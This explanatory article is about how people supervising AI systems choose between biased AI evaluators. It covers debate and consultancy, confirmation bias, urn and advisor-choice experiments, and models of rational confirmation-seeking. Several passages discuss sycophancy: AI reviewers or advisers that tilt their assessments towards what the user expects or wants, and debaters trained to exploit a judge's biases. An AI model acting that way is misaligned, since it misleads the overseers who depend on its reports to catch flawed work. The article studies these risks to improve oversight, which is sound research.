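# How human overseers choose between biased AI evaluators

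## Where human overseers choose between evaluators

People who supervise AI systems often cannot check the systems' work themselves. A program may run to thousands of lines, or a legal summary may require a specialist's judgment, so the supervisor asks a second AI system to assess the work. In many of these arrangements a person still makes the final decision, usually with some expectation of what the answer will be. Psychologists and economists have long studied how such expectations affect what people look for and what they believe. AI safety researchers also study this question, because several of their proposals for supervising advanced AI work only if the people involved choose well.

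For example, a manager must decide whether to accept software that an AI system wrote or send it back. Based on the system's earlier work, she is 75% sure that the software is sound. She has time to consult only one of two AI reviewers, and she knows how each is biased. The lenient reviewer passes all sound work but also some flawed work. The strict reviewer rejects all flawed work but also some sound work.

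The manager is the *overseer*, the person who must decide whether an AI system's output is right. The two reviewers are *evaluators*, the systems whose assessment she can consult. Her 75% is her *expectation*, or *prior*, which is the probability she gives to an answer before hearing from any evaluator. Both reviewers have a *bias by commission*, meaning they sometimes report falsely, and always in the same direction. An evaluator can also have a *bias by omission*, a tendency to stay silent more often when the truth lies in one direction. For example, a reviewer might confirm sound work but often return no comment on flawed work.

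### Methods that end in a human choice

*Scalable oversight* covers methods meant to let people supervise AI systems whose work they could not check unaided. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, describe the usual set-up, in which a trusted but weaker judge, human or machine, evaluates a powerful model that nobody fully trusts. The judge gets help from powerful models, often including the one being judged, and the methods differ mainly in how they organise that help.

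In *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. Developers can train the systems to win. The hope is that a true answer is easier to defend against an able opponent than a false one. The manager would read one system's case that the software is sound and another's case that it is flawed, and decide between them.

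In *consultancy*, a single AI system argues for one answer. Researchers use it mainly as a comparison for debate, and they assign the answer so that it is correct half the time, so a judge who always agrees with the consultant does no better than chance. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that experiments have found human and AI judges less accurate under this arrangement than under debate. In *open consultancy*, the system argues for the answer it chooses, which is closer to everyday use of AI systems. Roger introduced the term in 2024 for a version in which the system is also trained to be convincing, while Recchia and colleagues use it for the version without that training.

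Training on human preferences, best known in the form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, turns human choices into a target for the AI system. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) sets out the steps. People compare candidate responses and say which they prefer. Developers fit a reward model, a second system that predicts those preferences, and then train the language model to score highly on it. With enough comparisons, people's careless mistakes largely cancel out, but *systematic error*, which leans the same way across many cases, does not, and the training can carry it into the finished model. One feared result is *sycophancy*, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. A sycophantic reviewer would lean towards whatever the manager seemed to expect, whereas the manager's lenient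 reviewer leans towards passing the work whoever is asking.

### Choosing a source, a verdict or a grader

The manager makes a *choice of source* when she decides which reviewer to consult. If she hears both and they disagree, she makes a *choice of verdict* when she decides whom to believe. If her department receives a thousand pieces of software a month, she can't consult a reviewer about most of them. She might instead mark fifty herself, compare her marks with each reviewer's, and let the reviewer whose marks are closer to hers handle the rest. This is a *choice of grader*, and it settles many later cases at once.

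Debate asks the judge only for a verdict. The designer of the method has already decided whom the judge hears by making both sides speak, so the manager can't avoid the case against the software by consulting only the lenient reviewer, though she can still read that case carelessly. Consultancy also ends in a verdict, but *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used a version in which the judge questions the consultant and so has some say over what she hears. In preference training, people give a verdict each time they make a comparison. Developers have to choose a grader when they replace those people with an automated system.

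None of these methods has a set step in which the overseer freely chooses an evaluator. Overseers make that choice outside the methods, when they pick a reviewing tool or decide whether to get a second opinion, so researchers who study the formal methods have few opportunities to measure it.

In *Confirmation bias in search*, the psychologist Tom Stafford reserves "confirmation bias" for what people seek out and calls the dismissal of contrary evidence "biased assimilation". These terms would separate the first two choices. Few writers on AI oversight use them so strictly, but the distinction is useful. A manager who consults only the lenient reviewer may read its report fairly and still miss what the strict one would have caught. Another manager may consult both and discount the strict one. Requiring managers to consult both reviewers would help the first manager but not the second.

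### Confirmation bias, automation bias and ordinary prior knowledge

Confirmation bias, in the broad sense that Recchia and colleagues use, is a tendency to favour information that fits one's existing beliefs and neglect information that conflicts with them. Automation bias is a tendency to trust a machine too much, by assuming its solution is correct and paying too little attention to signs that it is not. When the machine contradicts the person, the two biases lead to opposite errors. Suppose the strict reviewer rejects the software. If its reason is poor and the manager drops her well-founded 75% at once, she shows automation bias. If its reason is good and she dismisses it because she expected a pass, she shows confirmation bias.

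In practice, automation bias and confirmation bias often occur together. Recchia and colleagues point out that even a trained judge may assume the model is highly competent, because otherwise no one would pay her to evaluate it. Agreeing with the model then also confirms what she already believed. An experiment that records only how often people agree with an AI system cannot distinguish between the two biases.

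A manager can make reasonable use of what she already knows without showing either bias. Imagine that a third reviewer, which leans neither way, is right four times in five and rejects the software. The manager expects 75 of 100 pieces like this one to be sound and 25 to be flawed. The reviewer would wrongly reject 15 of the sound ones and rightly reject 20 of the flawed ones, so a rejected piece is flawed in 20 cases out of 35, or about 57%. Someone with no prior expectation would put the chance of a flaw at 80%. A manager who settles on 57% has given her experience its proper weight. She would be biased if she stayed 75% sure that the software was sound, or if she started looking for faults in the reviewer only after it disagreed with her.

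The choice of source is harder to judge from outside, because the evaluator that leans towards one's expectation can be the better one to consult. The manager expects most of the software to be sound. The lenient reviewer makes mistakes only on flawed software, and the strict reviewer only on sound software, so if each errs equally often on the kind it can misjudge, the lenient one will mislead her less. A rejection from the lenient reviewer would also prove the software flawed, since it never rejects sound work, whereas a rejection from the strict reviewer might leave her thinking that the software was probably fine. In *Audi Alteram Partem*, Montanari and Nunnari (2024) derive the general rule that the confirming source is best unless the opposing one is sufficiently more reliable.

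This comparison treats the two possible mistakes as equally bad, but in safety work they may not be. If accepting flawed software could bring down a hospital's records system, and sending back sound software would waste only an afternoon, the manager has a good reason to consult the strict reviewer and act on its rejections, whatever verdict she expects from it.

*Confirmation-seeking* means choosing the source biased towards one's expectation, whether or not it is the more informative one. Consulting the evaluator most likely to agree with her doesn't by itself show that an overseer is confirmation-seeking, because that evaluator may also be the more informative one. Her choice reveals confirmation-seeking only when the opposing evaluator is more informative. In *How Do People Choose Between Biased Information Sources?*, Charness, Oprea and Yuksel (2018) ran a laboratory experiment with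 both kinds of case and found that confirmation-seeking was the most common mistaken rule people followed.

### What Irving and Askell asked of social scientists in 2019

The worry that a judge's own biases could spoil oversight arose soon after debate was proposed. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) described debate as amplifying both a judge's strengths and her weaknesses. A strong judge could follow arguments she would never have thought of and correct her biases once somebody pointed them out. But a judge with too much confirmation bias "might happily accept misleading sources of evidence" and refuse to hear why the evidence was wrong, and debaters trained to win before her would learn to exploit this. Irving and Askell suggested that debate might work only if the judge is above some threshold of ability, but they said this was only an intuition and that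 nobody knew whether people are above it.

AI systems in 2019 could not hold a serious debate in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed experiments using only people. Two people, one of them lying, would debate before a human judge on a question whose answer the experimenters knew but the judge did not. They had tried this informally. In one game the debaters could see a picture of a cat or a dog, while the judge saw only the rectangles they drew on it and a single pixel that each could reveal at the end. The honest player usually won. In a debate on theoretical computer science, the layperson who had watched it believed the liar, having misunderstood the question without the honest debater noticing. For the next debate they let the judge ask questions throughout, and all the judges identified the honest side. Irving and Askell offered these trials as illustrations and warned against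 treating them as data.

They also listed seven questions for social scientists: how well people judge without training, whether good judges can be told from bad ones, whether skill in one field carries over to another, whether training helps, what kinds of question people answer well, what rules of debate would make judging easier, and how several judges could work together. All seven concern how well people judge what they are shown, not whom they would choose to consult. Irving and Askell's announcement for OpenAI added that the company was hiring full-time social scientists to run the experiments.

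The machine half of their proposal is now feasible. Carro and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, argue both sides before human judges. Work on the human half has moved more slowly. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues wrote that there had been little empirical research on cognitive biases in scalable oversight.

### How direct the evidence is

No experiment published by autumn 2026 appears to have asked people to choose between AI evaluators that they know have opposing biases. Existing studies each cover parts of this situation.

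The studies by Charness and colleagues and by Montanari and Nunnari are the closest in structure to an overseer's choice between biased AI evaluators. Participants chose between two sources with opposing biases and then guessed whether something was true. But the sources were abstract devices in a laboratory game, and participants knew their exact error rates, which an overseer would seldom know for a real AI reviewer.

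In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) measured the values of 121 people with a questionnaire and showed each of them three AI advisers on eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a friend's party or prepare for work. The first adviser recommended the option that the person's values favoured and argued from those values. The second recommended the same option for other reasons. The third argued from the person's values for the opposite option, and it was the most popular. People said they would ask it in 40% of cases, against 31% for the first and 29% for the second. This is weak evidence against confirmation-seeking, because the researchers inferred the favoured option from the questionnaire and did not use it to predict what participants would actually decide. The dilemmas also had no correct answer, and participants had to work out each adviser's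 leaning from its replies. When the same people chose advisers for new tasks without seeing any advice first, they no longer preferred the contrary adviser.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) shows a clearer preference for agreement. Five hundred people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI system, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. However, they were choosing a conversation partner and had no output to check. *In Search of Vivid Deliberation or Reinforcing Echo?* describes 495 people selecting arguments from ChatGPT on political topics. They chose more arguments that agreed with their views than disagreed, but a single AI system supplied both kinds.

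*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024) tested the effect of disclosing an AI adviser's accuracy. Participants tried to spot lies in written discussions and could consult an adviser, but only some were told how accurate it was. The advisers differed in how often they were right but not in the direction of their mistakes, so the experiment could not show whether people prefer an adviser biased in their favour.

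The evidence is more direct for the choice of verdict. Carro and colleagues recorded what their human judges believed before a debate between AI systems, as other debate experiments have done. The coverage still has gaps. Liu and colleagues tested several judging biases on 369 people but left out confirmation bias because it is hard to induce through text alone.

How much of this carries over to oversight also depends on *feedback*, which means being told the correct answer after a decision. Experimenters can give participants feedback because they know the right answers. Overseers may never get it, since, as Irving and Askell noted, debate is meant for questions on which there is no other source of truth. The manager might learn within weeks that the software had failed, but a person judging an AI system's argument about a new drug or an unproved theorem might wait years.

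A trial now under way would come closer to testing how people choose a source. Thaler and Wang (2026), in *AI-Induced Confirmation Bias*, registered a plan in August 2026 to have people discuss their political views with an AI interviewer and then forecast events with an AI assistant, which in some cases can read the interview. They will test whether this access shifts the assistant's forecasts towards what the person already believed, and measure how much people would pay for an assistant that remembers them.

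## Choosing an adviser whose bias is disclosed: the urn experiment

Charness and colleagues studied how people choose between biased sources of information. Between January and June 2018, 344 participants in a laboratory at the University of California, Santa Barbara, saw a picture of an urn that held 20 balls, some green and some orange. They had to guess the colour of a ball that a computer would draw at random. Before guessing, they chose one of two computerised advisers and received a single message from it. The screen showed how often each adviser would send each message for a green ball and for an orange one, so participants knew the direction and size of its bias.

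The urn's contents set the participant's prior. With 15 green balls, the chance of green was 75%, the same as the manager's confidence in her software. The number of green balls changed between rounds (4, 5, 6, 14, 15 or 16), so a participant who expected green in one round might expect orange in the next. In six rounds the advisers were biased by commission, and in six they were biased by omission. Two more rounds were controls, in which both advisers were biased in the same direction and one was clearly better.

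In every round, participants stated in advance what they would guess after each message their adviser might send, and how likely they would then think each colour was. They got no feedback between rounds. At the end, the computer picked one round at random, and participants were paid $10 if their guess in that round was right. In half of the sessions, 158 people then played 12 more rounds with advisers the experimenters assigned. These rounds show what people could have done with advisers they had turned down.

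The numbers come from the August 2018 working paper. Charness and colleagues published the study in the *Journal of the European Economic Association* in 2021, and the published abstract also reports strong evidence of confirmation-seeking and less evidence of the opposite.

### Which adviser is better

Advice can improve a guess only by changing it. Someone who knows only that 15 of the 20 balls are green will guess green and be right 75% of the time. An adviser helps her by telling her when the ball is orange, without calling green balls orange.

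On average, 200 draws from this urn produce 150 green balls and 50 orange ones. Under commission, the confirming adviser always reports green for a green ball, but it reports orange for only 70% of the orange balls, or 35 of the 50. It falsely reports the other 15 as green. A participant who follows the adviser is therefore wrong about those 15 balls and right about the other 185, an accuracy of 92.5%.

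The opposing adviser always reports orange for an orange ball, but it also reports orange for 30% of the green ones. In 200 draws it reports orange 95 times, correctly for 50 balls and falsely for 45. A participant who follows it is right in 155 cases, or 77.5%, hardly better than with no adviser.

Under omission, each adviser may send an empty message but never a false one. The opposing adviser reveals 70% of orange balls and 30% of green ones. If the participant guesses green whenever it is silent, she is wrong only about the 15 orange balls it didn't reveal, so her accuracy is again 92.5%. The confirming adviser reveals 70% of green balls and 30% of orange ones, so it is silent on 45 green balls and 35 orange ones. Her best response to silence is still to guess green, but she is then wrong about the 35 orange balls, and her accuracy falls to 82.5%.

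The same steps give the accuracy for the other urns in the experiment, assuming that the participant makes the best possible use of every message:

| Green balls out of 20 | No adviser | Commission, confirming | Commission, opposing | Omission, confirming | Omission, opposing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 70% | 91% | 79% | 79% | 91% |
| 15 | 75% | 92.5% | 77.5% | 82.5% | 92.5% |
| 16 | 80% | 94% | 80% | 86% | 94% |

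With 16 green balls, the opposing adviser is worthless under commission because a report of orange is more often false than true. The participant should therefore guess green whatever the adviser reports.

Charness and colleagues point out that neither result requires any skill with probabilities. If both advisers sometimes report falsely, the chooser does better with the one that misreports the rarer colour. If both are truthful but sometimes silent, she does better with the one that reports the colour she would otherwise miss.

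A conclusive message helps a participant only if it changes her guess, so counting conclusive messages is a poor way to choose an adviser. Under commission, the opposing adviser never reports green for an orange ball, so all 105 of its green reports are conclusive, compared with only 35 conclusive reports from the confirming adviser. But those 105 reports match what she would have guessed anyway. Under omission, the confirming adviser gives more conclusive messages, 120 against 80, but most of them also match the guess she would have made without them.

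A participant who wants to be right should pick the confirming adviser under commission and the opposing one under omission. A certainty-seeker, who wants conclusive messages, does the reverse, picking the opposing adviser under commission and the confirming one under omission. A confirmation-seeker always picks the confirming adviser, and a contradiction-seeker always picks the opposing one. Each rule produces a different pattern of choices over the 12 rounds, and a person choosing at random would almost never produce any of them.

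### What people chose

Participants chose the better adviser in 64% of the commission problems and 52% of the omission problems, where guessing would have given 50%. They did equally well when the prior was stronger. In the control problems they chose the better adviser 89% of the time, so most of them understood the screen and cared about the money. They had trouble only when the two advisers leaned in opposite directions.

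The 64% overstates how well people reasoned, because someone who always seeks confirmation gets every commission problem right without thinking about it. People chose the confirming adviser 64% of the time under commission and 48% under omission, or 56% overall. Someone who always chose well would have chosen that adviser half the time, so the average tilt toward confirmation is mild.

Individuals had much stronger habits than the average suggests. Some participants chose the confirming adviser in all 12 problems, and a smaller number never chose it. When Charness and colleagues simulated thousands of people choosing at random, neither extreme appeared. They then sorted participants by the rule their choices followed. With up to two departures allowed per person, 70% of participants fit a rule, compared with under 8% of the random choosers. Among those who fit, 35% chose optimally and 35%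 were confirmation-seekers, each about a quarter of all participants. Another 17% were contradiction-seekers and 13% were certainty-seekers. If no departures are allowed, only 31% of participants fit any rule, and confirmation-seekers outnumber optimal choosers by 47% to 28%. A statistical model that estimated the error rate from the data put the two groups almost level, at 34% and 37%.

Participants who chose the better adviser improved on their prior about seven times as much as those who chose the worse one. Going by the table, the ratio would have been only about three if participants had used the messages perfectly. The rest of the gap arose because people also made poorer use of the worse adviser's messages. Optimal choosers achieved 91% of the improvement available to them, confirmation-seekers and contradiction-seekers between 43% and 48%, and certainty-seekers 19%.

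Charness and colleagues used the rounds with assigned advisers to estimate how much of this loss came from the choice itself. Wherever a person had chosen the worse adviser, they substituted the guesses that the same person made when assigned the better one. This raised confirmation-seekers from 41% of the possible improvement to 77%, contradiction-seekers from 41% to 88%, and certainty-seekers from 21% to 94%. These people could use good advice well once somebody else had chosen the adviser, which is encouraging for methods such as debate that settle in advance whom the judge will hear. Confirmation-seekers gained the least, though, and still missed 23% of the possible improvement with the better adviser.

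### Why they chose badly

Confirmation-seeking outside the laboratory has two common explanations. The first is that people enjoy having their beliefs confirmed or dislike having them challenged. The second is that they doubt the quality of any source that contradicts what they think they know, which can be sensible when that quality is uncertain. Charness and colleagues designed the task so that neither could apply. Participants have no attachment to a belief about the colour of a ball that changes every round. They can also read each adviser's exact error rates on the screen, so they don't need to judge its reliability by whether it agrees with them.

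Misreading the advisers' messages does not seem to explain the choices of optimal choosers or confirmation-seekers. Charness and colleagues used participants' stated beliefs to calculate how accurate each person should have expected to be with each adviser, and so which adviser those beliefs favoured. In both groups, people whose beliefs ranked the advisers correctly chose no better than the others. In the omission problems, 35% of confirmation-seekers held beliefs that favoured the opposing adviser, but these people still almost never picked it.

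The beliefs are a noisy measure, and participants gave them after making their choices, so a weak link could have gone undetected. The data are stronger evidence against a large role for misreading than against a small one.

Confirmation-seekers held less accurate beliefs than any other group. Yet like every other type of participant, they gave more weight, relative to what the messages warranted, to messages that contradicted the prior than to messages that supported it. In Stafford's terms, they showed confirmation bias in choosing a source but no biased assimilation of what it told them.

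The remaining explanation is a mistake in reasoning, which the participants described themselves. After the last round, Charness and colleagues asked them to write advice for a future participant, with a bonus for the advice that others found most useful. About 70% clearly described a rule, and it usually matched what they had done. Confirmation-seekers often recommended the adviser with "the highest accuracy for the color with the most balls". Contradiction-seekers argued that they could rely on luck for the common colour, so the adviser should be good at spotting the rare one.

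The confirmation-seekers' argument holds under commission, where an adviser that is wrong about the common colour will often mislead. It fails under omission, where no adviser misleads anyone and accuracy on the common colour doesn't help, because the participant would have guessed that colour correctly anyway. The contradiction-seekers' argument holds under omission but fails under commission, because it doesn't account for false alarms. Participants who chose well tended to ask for an adviser that would report the rare colour, but only when it was true.

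People who did well on tests of reasoning were more likely to choose well. One test was the Wason selection task, a puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. Among those who solved it, 51% were optimal choosers and 12% were confirmation-seekers, compared with 21% and 27% among those who failed it. This is a correlation within one group of participants, so it does not show whether teaching people to reason about sources would change what they choose. Charness and colleagues call for experiments to test this.

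### From coloured balls to software reviewers

The manager's problem has the same structure as the commission problem with 15 green balls. If her two reviewers have the same error rates as the advisers, the lenient one passes all sound work and 30% of flawed work, while the strict one rejects all flawed work and 30% of sound work. Out of 200 pieces of software, 150 of them sound, the lenient reviewer passes 15 flawed ones and the strict reviewer rejects 45 sound ones. If the two mistakes are equally bad, she should consult the lenient reviewer.

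Charness and colleagues paid the same $10 for a correct guess of either colour. The following example uses their error rates but weights the two kinds of mistake unequally, so it is an illustration and not their finding. If a missed flaw is twice as bad as a false alarm, the lenient reviewer's 15 mistakes count as 30 against the strict reviewer's 45, and the lenient reviewer is still the better choice. If a missed flaw is four times as bad, the 15 mistakes count as 60. The two reviewers are equal when it is three times as bad, and above that she should consult the strict one.

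The threshold of three is the odds that the software is sound, 75 to 25. As long as both reviewers are wrong equally often, the threshold is the same whether they are wrong 10% or 30% of the time. A manager who is 90% sure that the software is sound should switch only when a missed flaw is more than nine times as bad as a false alarm.

When reviewers omit findings, the better choice reverses at the same point but in the other direction. Suppose one reviewer identifies 70% of flawed pieces and vouches for only 30% of sound ones, while a second identifies only 30% of flawed pieces and vouches for 70% of sound ones. Neither makes a false report. If a missed flaw and a false alarm are equally bad, the manager does better with the first reviewer, accepting whatever it does not comment on. If a missed flaw is more than three times as bad as a false alarm, she does better with the second, provided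 that she sends back everything it does not vouch for instead of accepting the pieces it does not comment on. Of 200 pieces, she then returns 45 sound ones and accepts no flawed ones.

In both cases, the seriousness of a flaw has the same effect on her choice as a different prior would. If each of the 50 flawed pieces matters four times as much as each of the 150 sound ones, the flawed pieces outweigh the sound ones by 200 to 150, and she should choose a reviewer as though she expected the software to be flawed. So nobody can tell whether an overseer's choice of evaluator is a mistake without knowing how bad she thinks each error would be.

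The urn experiment also leaves out much of what an overseer deals with. Participants could read an adviser's bias off a screen, but a real AI reviewer comes with no table of error rates, so an overseer must learn its bias from experience. A real reviewer's report also usually contains reasons. If the strict reviewer's report flags a line of the program as faulty, the manager can check that line, and a false alarm may waste five minutes of her time instead of leading to a wrong decision. Participants could not check anything or pay for a second opinion.

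The manager may have motives that the experiment removed. She may have recommended the AI system to her department, or promised the software by Friday. Such motives could add to the confirmation-seeking found in the laboratory, but the laboratory figure is not necessarily a minimum, because a person with her name on the result might also think harder about whom to ask than a student does about a ball. The experiment establishes that confirmation-seeking can arise without any motive, which makes it likely to occur in dry technical work as well as in politics. The figure of a quarter describes participants in one laboratory and gives little idea of how many overseers would behave the same way.

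### Theories of when seeking confirmation is rational

In the urn problem, a person can get only one message, from one of two advisers. Economists and psychologists have modeled what a sensible person would do with more freedom, and in several of their models the best strategy looks much like confirmation bias.

In *Optimal Dynamic Allocation of Attention*, Che and Mierendorff (2018) let the decision-maker consult two oppositely biased news sources for as long as she likes, dividing a limited amount of attention between them. Depending on how sure she is at the start, her best plan is to act immediately, follow the source biased towards what she thinks likely, or follow the source biased against it. She never has reason to switch plans. If she starts with the source biased towards her view, it will usually make her more convinced, which gives her reason to keep consulting it. If she starts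 with the opposing source, she may grow steadily less sure until she splits her attention equally between the two. A person who reads only agreeable news for a month could therefore be following the best plan available to her.

Brody, Friston and colleagues (2026) defend a stronger claim in *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias*. They imagine a person who must decide between two hypotheses and can choose a source with any degree of bias towards either one. To minimise her chance of ending up with the wrong hypothesis, she should choose a neutral source when she is undecided, and a source increasingly biased towards one hypothesis as she becomes more confident in it.

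The advantage grows when she can choose again after every answer. If *p* is her probability for one hypothesis before a reading and *q* her probability afterwards, the best choice of source gives

*q*(1 − *q*) = *p*(1 − *p*) × *c*,

where *c* is a number below one that depends on how different the two hypotheses are. The product on the left is large when she is unsure and small when she is nearly certain, and it shrinks by the same factor whichever answer she receives. This has two consequences. She needs to remember only the latest answer, since the earlier ones have already shaped her choice of source. And her chance of error falls exponentially with the number of readings. With the hypotheses as far apart as in the paper's worked example, a person who starts out 70% sure would cut her risk of error from 30% to about 5% in ten readings.

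These results depend on an unusual assumption that Brody and colleagues borrow from the mathematics of quantum theory, in which the order of two observations can affect the conclusion. They suppose that people often cannot hold two perspectives at once, not that anything quantum happens in the brain. Their impressive comparison is with someone who must use a single fixed source throughout, so part of the gain comes from being free to choose. Each source in the model always gives one of two answers, so none resembles the advisers in the omission problems, who might stay silent. Those were the problems in the urn experiment where seeking confirmation hurt participants most.

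One of their examples shows that "more informative" can mean two different things. A reader who is 70% sure of a hypothesis must choose between two newspapers. The one closer to her view would reduce her risk of error from 30% to 27%. The other carries nearly twice as much information, by the standard measure of how much a person can learn about the truth from an observation, but it leaves her risk of error at 30% because it would never shift her confidence enough to change her decision. Charness and colleagues judged advisers by the accuracy of the final guess, which favors the first newspaper. An overseer who will have to revisit her decision later might reasonably prefer the second. Brody and colleagues consider it an open question which standard people follow.

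Their model assumes that every source is genuine, meaning that it carries a true signal mixed with unbiased noise. They warn that if somebody designs a source to mislead, a preference for agreeable sources lets the designer push beliefs in any direction they like. This warning matters more for AI evaluators than for newspapers.

*On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds* (2025) defends confirmation-seeking on different grounds. Changing one's mind takes mental effort and can damage one's standing with other people, so a person may rationally avoid evidence that would force her to do so. This might describe a manager who has publicly backed an AI system, but it cannot explain the choices in the urn experiment, where participants could change their minds about a ball without effort or harm to their standing. This sense of "rational" is also of little help to oversight. Avoiding an awkward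 reversal may serve the manager's interests, but her department asked her to find out whether the software works.

An AI system can adjust its bias to the person asking, whereas all of these accounts treat a source's bias as fixed before anyone consults it. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) models an adviser that knows more than the user and whose objectives are to be accurate and to make her feel well served. This gives it an incentive to tilt its advice towards what she would like to believe. A naive user mistakes the tilt for information. A sophisticated user expects the tilt and corrects for it, but she still learns less because the adviser's messages have become less responsive to the facts, and she cannot recover the information they leave out. Telling users about the bias would therefore solve only part of the problem, whereas in the urn experiment,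 knowing an adviser's bias gave a participant all she needed to use the advice well.

The model also distinguishes what a person expects from what she wants, which the idea of confirmation bias tends to conflate. Egorov and Sonin find that the distortion is milder when the two coincide and most harmful when they diverge. If this result carries over from politics to software, an obliging reviewer is less of a risk to a manager who wants and expects a pass than to a colleague who wants a pass but privately doubts the work. The reviewer would have the most reason to reassure the colleague, even though she most needs an honest answer.

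Egorov and Sonin also propose a way to measure the problem without knowing the truth. An investigator varies the preferences and prior beliefs that users state to the adviser, independently of each other, and uses the changes in its advice to infer how much it still responds to the facts. For software, the manager would submit the same program several times, sometimes saying they hope it passes and sometimes saying they expect it to fail.

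## Choosing an adviser from experience, with and without feedback

Charness and colleagues told their participants exactly how often each adviser would mislead them. The manager must instead rely on her memory of working with her two AI reviewers. She may recall that one usually agreed with her and the other often didn't. If she later found out whether the software worked, she may also recall which reviewer was right. In *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, Jaquiery and Yeung (2024) tested how people use both kinds of experience when they choose whom to consult.

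They ran nine online experiments and analysed the choices of 360 people. Each person first worked with two computerised advisers, one after the other. As the task continued, the person chose which of the two to hear from on every question. Participants always answered before seeing any advice and could revise their answer afterwards.

In three experiments, two boxes of dots flashed for about a third of a second, and participants judged which box held more. The program adjusted the difficulty so that they were right about 71% of the time without help. They heard from each adviser 60 times before choosing between them, and they got no feedback on their answers. The other six experiments used historical events, such as Roger Bannister's four-minute mile. In most of these, participants said whether the event came before or after a given year, and 59% of their unaided answers were right. They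 had 10 to 15 questions with each adviser before choosing. In three of the six, they saw the correct answer after each of these questions.

Jaquiery and Yeung paired the advisers in three ways. Some participants chose between an adviser that was right 80% of the time and one that was right about 60% of the time. Others chose between two advisers of roughly equal accuracy, one of which agreed with them more often (77% against 52% for dots, 80% against 59% for dates). The rest chose between an adviser that was usually right and one that usually echoed the answer they had just given. The table shows how often they picked the adviser named first in each row.

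| Choice between | Dots, no feedback | Dates, no feedback | Dates, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate or less accurate | 57% | 45% | 67% |
| More agreeing or less agreeing | 61% | 63% | 52% |
| Agreeing or accurate | 46% | 51% | 17% |

Without feedback, people leaned towards the adviser that agreed with them more (63%). With feedback, they had no clear preference (52%). The difference between these two figures was not statistically significant, so it is not good evidence that feedback reduces the preference for agreement. The evidence that feedback helps people find an accurate adviser is much firmer. Feedback raised the choice of the more accurate adviser from 45% to 67% and cut the choice of the echoing adviser from 51% to 17%, and both differences were significant.

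Jaquiery and Yeung had expected people to choose the echoing adviser more often than the accurate one when there was no feedback, but they didn't. Choices varied widely around the averages of 46% and 51%. Some people always chose the accurate adviser, some always chose the echoing one, and the rest were spread between these extremes. Perhaps some participants valued agreement while others detected accuracy. Jaquiery and Yeung also consider it possible that people who could not tell the advisers apart settled on one for arbitrary reasons. Each person took part in only one experiment, so it is impossible to tell from the data whether a preference for agreement is a lasting trait.

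*Psychology of advisor choice*, a chapter of Jaquiery's thesis, raises the possibility that people simply like agreement when it doesn't make them less accurate. This would fit the dots experiments, where the adviser that agreed more was exactly as accurate as the other. For dates, however, the adviser that agreed more was right slightly less often, and its advice improved participants' answers by 4 percentage points, compared with 9 for the other adviser.

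### Why agreement can stand in for accuracy

Preferring an adviser who agrees with you sounds like vanity, but without feedback it can be a reasonable way to find a good one. Suppose the manager forms her own verdict on each piece of software before reading the review, and is right with probability *q*. The reviewer is right with probability *a*, and its mistakes are unrelated to hers. Since there are only two possible verdicts, they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong:

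agreement rate = *qa* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *a*).

If the manager is right 71% of the time, like the participants who counted dots, a reviewer with 80% accuracy will agree with her in 62.6% of cases (0.71 × 0.80 + 0.29 × 0.20), and a reviewer with 60% accuracy will agree in 54.2%. She can therefore tell that the first reviewer is better without learning any of the correct answers.

The method depends on her own accuracy. If she is right only 55% of the time, the same two reviewers agree with her in 53% and 51% of cases. In general, the gap in agreement equals the gap in accuracy multiplied by 2*q* − 1, so it shrinks to zero as her accuracy *q* falls to 50%. On questions that she gets wrong more often than not, the worse reviewer agrees with her more often than the better one does. At 40% accuracy, she would agree with the better reviewer 44% of the time and with the worse one 48%.

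Small gaps between reviewers also take many reviews to detect. A manager with 71% accuracy would need to compare about 185 reviews from each reviewer to have a 95% chance that the better one has agreed with her more often. At 55% accuracy, she would need about 3,400 from each. This is discouraging for scalable oversight, which is meant for cases that people find hard to judge.

The results for accuracy in the table fit this account. On the dots task, the more accurate adviser was expected to agree with a participant about five more times than its rival over the 60 questions, and people came to prefer it slightly. On the dates task, the expected difference over 15 questions was about half an agreement, and without feedback people showed no preference for the more accurate adviser. However, Jaquiery and Yeung found no significant correlation between how often an adviser had actually agreed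 with a person and how strongly that person preferred it. This was a weak test, because they had deliberately kept agreement rates similar across participants.

Judging advisers by agreement also makes good ones look worse than they are. Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, point out that people who treat agreement rate as accuracy will underestimate a good adviser unless they are always right themselves. The manager would think the reviewer with 80% accuracy was right only 62.6% of the time. She could correct for this if she knew her own accuracy, but that is hard to learn without feedback.

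Pescetelli and Yeung propose that people give more weight to an adviser's agreement or disagreement when they feel sure of their own answer, which works better than counting agreements. If the manager is right 90% of the time on routine database code, two reviewers whose accuracy on that code differs by 20 points will differ by 16 points in how often they agree with her. She learns far more about the reviewers from those cases than from cryptography, where she is nearly guessing. But to use those cases to choose a reviewer for cryptography, she must assume that the reviewer who is better on database code is also better on cryptography.

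### When the adviser shares the overseer's errors

The formula assumes that the manager and the reviewer make unrelated mistakes. Suppose the manager has no time to inspect the software and always expects a pass, because she knows that three-quarters of it is sound. A reviewer that passed everything would always agree with her but be right in only 75% of cases. Her strict reviewer, with the error rates from the urn experiment, would agree with her in 52.5% of cases and be right in 77.5%. Her agreement with a reviewer is now just the share of software it passes, so choosing by agreement favours the lenient reviewer, which makes the same mistakes she would have made alone.

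Jaquiery and Yeung built a milder version of this problem into the dots task. The echoing adviser repeated the participant's answer 80% of the time, whether or not that answer was right, so it was correct in 62.6% of cases. The accurate adviser was correct in 80% of cases and agreed with the participant in 62.6%, so ranking the two by agreement would have put the less accurate one first.

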